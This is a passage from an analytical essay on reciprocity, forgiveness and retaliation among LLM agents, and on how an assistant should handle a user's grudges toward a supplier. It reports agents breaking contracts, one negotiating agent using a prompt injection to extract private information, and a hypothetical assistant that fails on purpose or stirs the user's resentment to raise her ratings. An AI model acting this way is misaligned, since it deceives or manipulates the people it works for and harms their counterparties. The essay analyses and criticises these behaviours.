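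In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt described the partner as cooperative, but not if it described the partner as competitive. Gemini 3's result differs from the 0% in Affonso's data, so a sentence about the partner's character may be enough to change how a model ends a game. Overall, models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive, although the description was unrelated to how the partner played.

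Claude's stated reasons for retaliating don't match its last-round behavior very well. After a defection early in one game, it explained that retaliating would show it didn't tolerate exploitation and would give the partner an incentive to change. Those reasons depend on there being later rounds, so they don't apply in round 20, the last one. De Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations.

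Forgiveness also changes with the setting. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired each of four models with a copy of itself and told both copies that one had just defected while the other cooperated. Each could apologize before the two chose their next moves. The table shows how often each side cooperated after the defector apologized.

| Model | The defector | The betrayed partner |
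|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after 46% of defections here, compared with 0.4% in Affonso's games. The apology may explain part of the difference, but these games also had different payoffs and gave the models much less history. When Claude defected without apologizing, its partner cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 76% when it apologized. The apologies may not have caused this difference, because Claude chose when to apologize and may have done so in games where cooperation would have resumed anyway.

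Apologies also did not reliably predict what a model would do next. Mistral apologized even when it was the one betrayed. In all 30 such games without earlier history, both copies apologized and then defected.

AI agents seem to retaliate against defection more reliably than they return cooperation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models act as customers and suppliers under written contracts. The models defected in response to a defection in 89.5 to 100% of the relevant games, but they also frequently defected on counterparties who were honoring the contract. A Claude Opus 5 supplier deliberately broke its contract once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. An observer who saw only how these agents treated defectors would mistake them for reciprocators.

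### Gossip among selfish agents

Language models can also sustain indirect reciprocity when it benefits them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize their own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair met twice. In one version, the recipient sent the whole community a message about what the donor had done, while in the other, nobody else found out.

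Selfish agents have no reason to help if nobody else finds out, however long the game lasts. If messages are public and the game has no fixed end, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is above the cost of helping divided by the benefit, the same threshold as in direct reciprocity. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
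|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models, and these mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip. Some of the others kept helping even though it no longer benefited them. The reasoning models therefore behaved like the selfish planner, as instructed. An observer who saw only ordinary rounds could easily have concluded that these models valued people who help others.

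When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the other agents helped it less and less as reports about it spread. Free-form messages worked better than ratings of 1 or 0, and cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had ratings but no agreement on what the ratings meant.

### What errors do to strict reciprocators

Among agents that never make mistakes, tit-for-tat works well. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players each do the opposite of what they intend in 5% of rounds. Let $x_t$ be the chance that a player helps in round $t$. The player helps if the partner helped in the last round and the player doesn't slip, or if the partner refused and the player does slip:

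$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.05\,(1 - x_t) = 0.05 + 0.9\,x_t$$

In the long run, $x$ stops changing, so $x = 0.05 + 0.9x$, which gives $x = 0.5$. The players start at 0.95 and approach this value gradually:

$$x_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(0.9)^t$$

The chance of help is 67% in round 10 and 56% in round 20. A lower error rate only delays the decline. With any error rate between zero and one half, two tit-for-tat players end up helping half the time.

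If Ana refuses Ben by accident, he refuses her in the next round, just as she goes back to helping. She then refuses him, and they take turns refusing until another mistake leaves both helping or both refusing. Each pattern lasts until the next mistake, and in the long run the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. In the donation game, each earns an average of 1 per round, compared with 1.9 for two players who always try to help.

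A more forgiving player intends to help after a refusal with some probability $g$. Including slips, this player helps with probability 0.95 after help and $0.05 + 0.9g$ after a refusal. Solving for the long-run rate as before gives

$$x = \frac{0.05 + 0.9\,g}{0.1 + 0.9\,g}$$

Forgiveness also makes a player easier to exploit. A selfish partner who gives up 1 to help raises the chance of getting 3 in the next round by $0.9(1-g)$. So helping is worthwhile for the partner only if $2.7\,\delta\,(1-g) \ge 1$, where $\delta$ is the chance of another round.

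| Chance of forgiving a refusal ($g$) | Long-run cooperation between two such players | Lowest δ at which a selfish partner would help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 88% | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 91% | 0.74 |
| 2/3 | 93% | None |

Forgiving one refusal in three recovers most of the lost cooperation and still gives a selfish partner a reason to help if the relationship is reasonably long. Forgiving two in three raises cooperation by only about five more points, and a selfish partner then does better by always refusing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent instead handles errors by judging each refusal against the partner's whole record.

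The language models that look most like tit-for-tat have the same problem. Suppose two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 responded only to each other's last move, at the rates Affonso measured. Their long-run rate of cooperation would be

$$\frac{0.045}{(1 - 0.928) + 0.045} \approx 38\%$$

Affonso says that forgiving 4 to 9% of defections keeps a pair from getting permanently stuck. That is true, but the games lasted only ten rounds, and at 4.5% two copies that had both defected would need about 11 rounds on average before either tried cooperating again. This calculation is only illustrative, because the measured rates combine several games and opponents and because some of the refusals were probably deliberate. However, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark of strategies written by language models found Claude markedly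 sensitive to random errors.

Errors also mislead a reward learner. When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, the learner sees each of them help half the time. A model that assumes each player's concern for the other is fixed estimates that concern at one third, the point where a player is indifferent between helping and not helping. Yet either player would help about 91% of the time with a partner who always tried to help.

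### How people treat AI partners

Many records of human behavior now involve interactions with machines, and people don't treat machines quite as they treat each other. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human partner, but they returned its cooperation less and exploited it more.

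The models of reciprocity described earlier suggest several reasons why people might cooperate less with an AI than with a person. Someone who shares because they dislike being ahead has little reason to share with a machine that has no use for money. Someone who rewards good character will do so only if they think the machine has one. A person who treats help as a debt might repay the machine anyway, though. Since participants expected equal cooperation from both kinds of partner, low expectations of the AI can't easily explain the gap. It seems to come from what people think they owe a machine, or from doubt that anyone benefits when the machine does well.

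Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, telling them that their partner would be either a person or an artificial agent. For one group, GPT-4 predicted the participant's next move before choosing its own. Both players cooperated slightly more often in this group, and participants were more likely to think they were playing with a person. The experiment can't show whether participants responded to how the model played or to what they thought it was. It also had no group playing against real people, so it doesn't measure the gap that Karpus and colleagues found.

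A reward learner that ignores the difference between people and machines will misjudge how much someone cares about either. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.6 on the payoff of a person who has just helped her and 0 on a machine's payoff, whatever the machine has done. At $\beta = 5$, taking each round by itself, she returns a person's help 98% of the time and a machine's less than 1% of the time. If half her partners are machines and the learner doesn't record which ones, it observes her returning help 49% of the time and estimates a weight of 0.33, which is too low for people and too high for machines.

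The data used to teach machines about altruism can have this flaw. In the onion-sharing experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, a computer controlled the player who needed onions. If some participants suspected this, the learned rewards may understate how much they would share with a person. Ana's behavior depends on whom she believes she is dealing with, so the learner has to include that belief in the state, along with the partner's conduct.

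The way an AI reciprocates also affects the record of a person's behavior. Suppose Ana plays tit-for-tat with a 5% chance of slipping each round, and her partner is an AI that follows Grim, as GPT-4 seemed to. In 37% of ten-round games, she will slip at least once in the first nine rounds. The AI then refuses her for the rest of the game, and she soon refuses it too. If a learner is given only the later rounds, its data will show her repeatedly refusing to help, although she would have kept helping a more forgiving partner.

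## What an assistant should do with its user's reciprocity

Suppose an AI assistant has worked for Ana long enough to learn how she treats people who let her down. It could use this knowledge to predict what she will do, to represent what she wants, or to act toward others on her behalf.

To predict Ana, the assistant only needs a model that matches her behavior. If she turns down nine in ten offers from companies that have broken a promise to her, it can stop drafting acceptances to such offers, whatever her reasons. To represent what she wants, it needs the right explanation for that behavior, because resentment, bargaining tactics and a mistaken belief can all lead to the same refusals. To act for her, it also has to know whom it is dealing with and whether she wants it to treat them this way, and its actions affect people who never agreed to her standards.

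A flexible enough history-dependent reward can fit any strategy, so even if an assistant had predicted Ana's refusals perfectly, that wouldn't justify it in refusing people on her behalf.

### A supplier that broke a promise

Ana now owns a bakery. Last year a flour supplier's AI agent promised her a delivery by Friday, and the flour arrived on Monday. She has since turned down three offers from this supplier, although each was the cheapest she had. Today she asks her assistant to order flour. The supplier's agent offers it for €900, and the next-best offer, from a rival, is €1,000. A late delivery would cost Ana €400 in lost sales. The assistant estimates a 10% chance that this supplier delivers late and no chance that the rival does. Accepting is therefore worth $100 - 0.1 \times 400 = 60$ euros to her on average. The supplier would make a profit of €150.

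Her past refusals may have been instrumental, meant to teach the supplier that late deliveries cost it business. Suppose one more refusal would halve the chance of a late delivery on every later order, saving her €20 per order. Refusing costs her €60 now, so it pays only if she expects more than three later orders. If each order leads to another with probability $\delta$, the expected number of later orders is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is above three when $\delta$ is above 0.75. In a one-off deal, the assistant should accept because there are no later orders for a refusal to improve.

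Ana may instead dislike seeing the supplier profit after what it did. If her weight on its profit has fallen to −0.5, the €150 counts as a loss of €75 to her, and accepting is worth −€15. This gives her a reason to refuse even if she will never deal with the supplier again. But each euro off the price is worth €1.50 to her, because she gains it and the supplier loses it, so a discount of just over €10 would change her mind. A weight this low would be unusual, since the average weight in the Zurich experiments stayed above zero even after unkind treatment. The assistant would therefore need good evidence before assuming it.

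Ana may instead have refused because she thought the supplier would be late 40% of the time, which would make accepting worth −€60. That was a reasonable guess after the late delivery. The assistant estimates a 10% chance of lateness because the supplier has since replaced its scheduling software and delivered reliably to other customers, which Ana doesn't know.

| Why Ana refused | One-off deal | Continuing relationship |
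|---|---|---|
| To deter late deliveries | Accept | Refuse this order if she expects more than three later ones |
| She resents the supplier | Refuse, unless it takes €10 off | The same, though a discount may also restore her goodwill |
| She thought it was unreliable | Show her the new evidence, then accept | The same, perhaps starting with a small order |

If nobody shows Ana the new evidence, she will refuse again. A model would be correct to predict this, but an assistant that refuses on her behalf because of that prediction costs her €60.

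The assistant may not have to find out which explanation is true. Suppose it asks the supplier to pay Ana €400 if the flour is late. Accepting is then worth €100 to her, however likely a delay is, and she has nothing left to deter as long as later orders have the same clause. The clause also lowers the supplier's expected profit to €110. If she resents the supplier, that profit counts as a €55 loss to her, but the deal is still worth €45. If the supplier agrees, that is also some evidence that it is reliable, because a supplier that expected to be late more than 37.5% of the time would expect to lose money on these terms.

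If the supplier refuses the clause, the assistant needs to ask Ana why she turned down the earlier offers.

### Why an assistant might carry over her reciprocity

One argument for acting on a user's reciprocity is that an assistant should be faithful to the user's values. If Ana would rather pay more than deal with a company that let her down, that is her choice because it is her money. An assistant that quietly bought from the company anyway would be replacing her values with its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, includes respect for a user's right to decide matters within their own life.

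An assistant can be faithful to Ana's choices or to her reasons, but whenever her circumstances change, it can't be faithful to both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values. It proposes aligning an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. The supplier would then have a say in what assistants may do to it on Ana's behalf. A defender of fidelity can reply that someone who buys for a client is normally expected to respect the client's choice of supplier, even a petty one. That seems right, but it wouldn't extend to lying to the supplier because Ana is angry.

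The other argument is deterrence. Suppose the supplier can save €120 by serving another customer first and delivering Ana's flour late. If she responds by skipping her next order, the supplier loses €150 with probability $\delta$, so it does better to deliver on time when $\delta$ is above 0.8. If her assistant always takes the cheapest offer, the supplier loses nothing by delivering late.

Agents that are too accommodating get exploited. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. But a firm rule against giving away stock would have protected that shop even if the agent remembered nothing about who had tried to take advantage of it. Memory matters more for broken promises, because when a partner makes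 a promise, an agent usually can't tell whether the partner will keep it.

Deterrence is also more complicated for an assistant than for a person, because copies of the same assistant may deal with the same supplier for thousands of customers. Ana's one-off deal is then one round of a very long repeated game. Askell and Carlsmith use this point to argue for honesty. Because Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same reasoning could support refusing an unreliable supplier even when Ana will never buy from it again. But she would lose €60 to protect strangers, and she should at least know that. If thousands of assistants refused the supplier together, they would also be boycotting it when none of their users had chosen to.

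### Why it might not

Ana might reject the retaliation if she thought about it. People's anger usually fades, and an assistant relying on its records could go on refusing the supplier long after she would have forgiven it. She may also have refused in the past because she felt she was supposed to. But guessing what Ana would think on reflection can be just as presumptuous as copying what she did in anger, since some people hold a grudge for years and fully stand by it. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by asking her, preferably before a negotiation starts.

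Retaliation can also harm third parties. The supplier's drivers lose work, and Ana's customers may pay more for bread. This is a weak objection to buying flour elsewhere, since every purchase disappoints the sellers who didn't get it. It is a much stronger objection to active punishment, such as posting a misleading review or placing a large order in order to cancel it. An assistant that puts a negative weight on the supplier's payoff treats refusing to buy and doing harm as points on one scale, so it will move from refusal to harm whenever harm requires little enough sacrifice from Ana.

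Another problem is mistaken identity. A company can replace its AI agent overnight, and two unrelated companies can use the same model. If the assistant's grudge attaches to the model, it will punish a company that did nothing. Attaching it to the company that made the promise is more sensible, but the assistant can still misidentify the company. Suppose 2% of the companies that contact it have cheated a customer, and its check catches all of them but wrongly flags 3% of the others. The share of flagged companies that really cheated is then

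$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 40\%$$

so most of its retaliation would hit innocent companies. Better records would reduce the error, and the assistant can ask a flagged company for a guarantee instead of refusing it.

Finally, other agents can fake good conduct. Suppose Ana's assistant returns to good terms with anyone who keeps a promise. A dishonest agent could spend €50 keeping ten promises on small orders, then gain €500 by breaking one on a large order. The same trick could mislead the assistant's beliefs about the agent's character, so this isn't an argument against reciprocity in particular. The assistant can give more weight to promises that were expensive to keep, much as Cabral and colleagues scored kindness by the size of the loss a player accepted. It can also limit how much Ana stands to lose on any one order, and it should keep her rule for forgiving people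 private, since an agent who knew the rule could do the minimum needed to satisfy it.

The assistant therefore seems to have better reason to remember a partner's conduct than to resent it on Ana's behalf. A record of late deliveries changes the estimated cost of the next order and can justify a refusal that benefits her later. The assistant can use the record in both ways without treating the supplier's loss as a good thing. If Ana wants the supplier to lose her business as an end in itself, she can say how much extra she is willing to pay, and the assistant can treat that amount as a limit.

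### Developers' rules for dealing with other agents

Developers currently write most of the standards for these cases themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from everyone else in a conversation. If Claude negotiated for Ana, she would be a principal and the supplier's agent would be a "non-principal agent". The document gives negotiating against another person's AI agent as an example of this arrangement.

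Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion once it becomes clear that they are adversarial or mean harm.

Under these rules, courtesy and trust depend on how the other agent behaves, but honesty doesn't. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should practically never tell anyone an outright lie or set out to mislead them, but may withhold information. So if Ana thinks a supplier that misled her deserves to be misled in return, Claude should not mislead it for her, but it doesn't have to reveal the highest price she would pay. Suspicion is closer to a changed belief than to retaliation. A suspicious negotiator checks claims and asks for guarantees,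 which protects Ana whether or not it hurts the supplier. The guidance leaves open how long suspicion should last, and whether a promise broken last year makes a polite agent count as adversarial today.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a third party can mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. Its remedy is the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. This would protect Ana from a supplier's agent that tried to give her assistant orders. But it doesn't settle how her assistant should respond to a broken promise, which isn't an instruction.

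More specific rules may follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish summary of *Financial Times* reporting, writes that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome. The company has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". Ana could use such a document to say whether old grudges count and how much she would give up to act on them.

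### What happened when agents bargained for people

Anthropic has run two markets in which Claude agents traded real goods for its employees. In *Project Deal* (2026), held in December 2025, agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents never checked with the people they represented, and Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

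Some participants asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. One wrote that the market would be with his coworkers, "so it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." The agents would trade for a week, but he would see these people afterward, so a model that treated each sale as a one-off would have missed what he cared about.

Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect whether an item sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. The median price was only $12, yet for the same item, a seller represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, received $2.68 more on average than one represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

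People mostly didn't notice when their agent got them a worse price. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. They also rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. If people can't tell that they got a worse price, they may not notice that their agent has been punishing a supplier they had forgiven.

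Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled market in which employees at six offices exchanged books. According to Colliander, 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to make sure that everyone else got a book they liked too. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results six times as much. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report on the same experiment, adds that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that nobody would go home without one. Their instructions allowed this, but it shows that an agent's concern for third parties can leave its own user worse off.

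Laboratory results also give little support for tough negotiating. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations over employment contracts, leases and other deals. Colliander reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold, ruthless ones. Some agents also developed new tactics, and one tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information with a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow a stranger's instructions. Such attempts are a practical reason to limit how much an assistant discloses about how its user treats people who let her down.

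None of this is direct evidence about reciprocity, because Anthropic compared agents that were tough with everyone to agents that were friendly with everyone, and nobody in its markets had a history of broken promises with the other side. A supplier that expects to sell to Ana every month is in a different position from a colleague with one book to swap. Reciprocity matters most between long-lived peers with their own goals, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents now stumble when they have to treat each other as such peers, though they work well together when they can treat each other as tools.

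The book market shows how little an agent may know about its user. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would have given 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. It is probably harder to learn from a short chat how someone feels about a supplier that let them down than which books they like.

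### The assistant is a partner too

An assistant that works with Ana every day can learn much more about her. But it is also one of her partners, and how she treats it depends on how it has treated her. Suppose she rejects 80% of its proposals in the week after it makes a mistake and 20% at other times, whoever the proposals are about. By chance, eight of the supplier's ten offers arrive in the week after a mistake, but only two in ten offers from other companies do. She will reject 68% of the supplier's offers and 32% of the others. An assistant that leaves its own mistakes out of the record would conclude that she holds a grudge against the supplier, when she was annoyed with the assistant.

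The dependence can also help a learner infer the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner and a person who share a reward that only the person knows. The learner commits to a policy, the person sees it and responds, and the learner uses the response to narrow down the reward. The learner is the person's only partner and changes the person's environment by switching policies, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis changed an agent's environment by giving it new partners.

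Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds optimally and the learner can set any transition probabilities, there is some learner policy for which the person's response identifies the reward up to scale and an added constant. They acknowledge that so much control is a very strong assumption, and they also tested less powerful learners in simulation. In one test, a person steered a cart through a grid of 49 cells to collect three prizes. The learner didn't know where the prizes were, but at each step it could unlock two of the four doors around the cart. It estimated the reward much better by watching the person respond to new door policies than by watching more journeys under the same policy. This also held when the person made Boltzmann errors and the learner saw only the journeys.

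An assistant could use the same idea to find out whether Ana forgives. It would let her down on purpose, then perform well, and see whether she trusts it again. There are several objections to this:

- Ana loses whatever the failed task was worth to her, and she never agreed to the experiment.
- The assistant would have to pretend that it was doing its best. Askell and Carlsmith rule this out for Claude, which should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.
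- The answer may apply only to machines, since people return an AI's cooperation less than a person's.
- The test can change what it is supposed to measure. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the learner affects what happens but not what the person values. If Ana's values depend on how others treat her, a deliberate failure changes them, and the damage lasts longest if she turns out to be someone who never forgives.

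Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this last problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, replaces a single reward function with a family $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's current values. The same event can be worth different amounts under different $\theta$, and the AI's actions can influence $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods may reward an AI for influencing people in questionable ways.

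In Ana's reward machine, for example, $\theta$ has two values, good terms and bad terms. As before, taking help without returning it is worth 2.4 to her on good terms and 3 on bad terms, so an assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction after each deal could raise its score by reminding her of the late flour just before she rates the result. The reminder would make her more resentful without getting her a better deal.

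An assistant that serves Ana's current values may preserve a grudge she would be glad to lose, but one that serves her later values has a reason to shape them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing values and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

But an assistant can learn through interaction without betraying its user. In the main algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner always picks a policy that would be best under some reward it hasn't yet ruled out, so it explores by helping in ways that might be right. Ana's assistant could present the supplier's offer with a guarantee one month and without one the next, if both are real offers, and tell her that it is trying to learn what matters to her. It will also make some accidental mistakes and can learn from how she responds. It can also ask her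 whether she would use the supplier again if the supplier paid for the late delivery. Her answer may not match what she would do, but she can see what the assistant is trying to find out and can refuse to answer.
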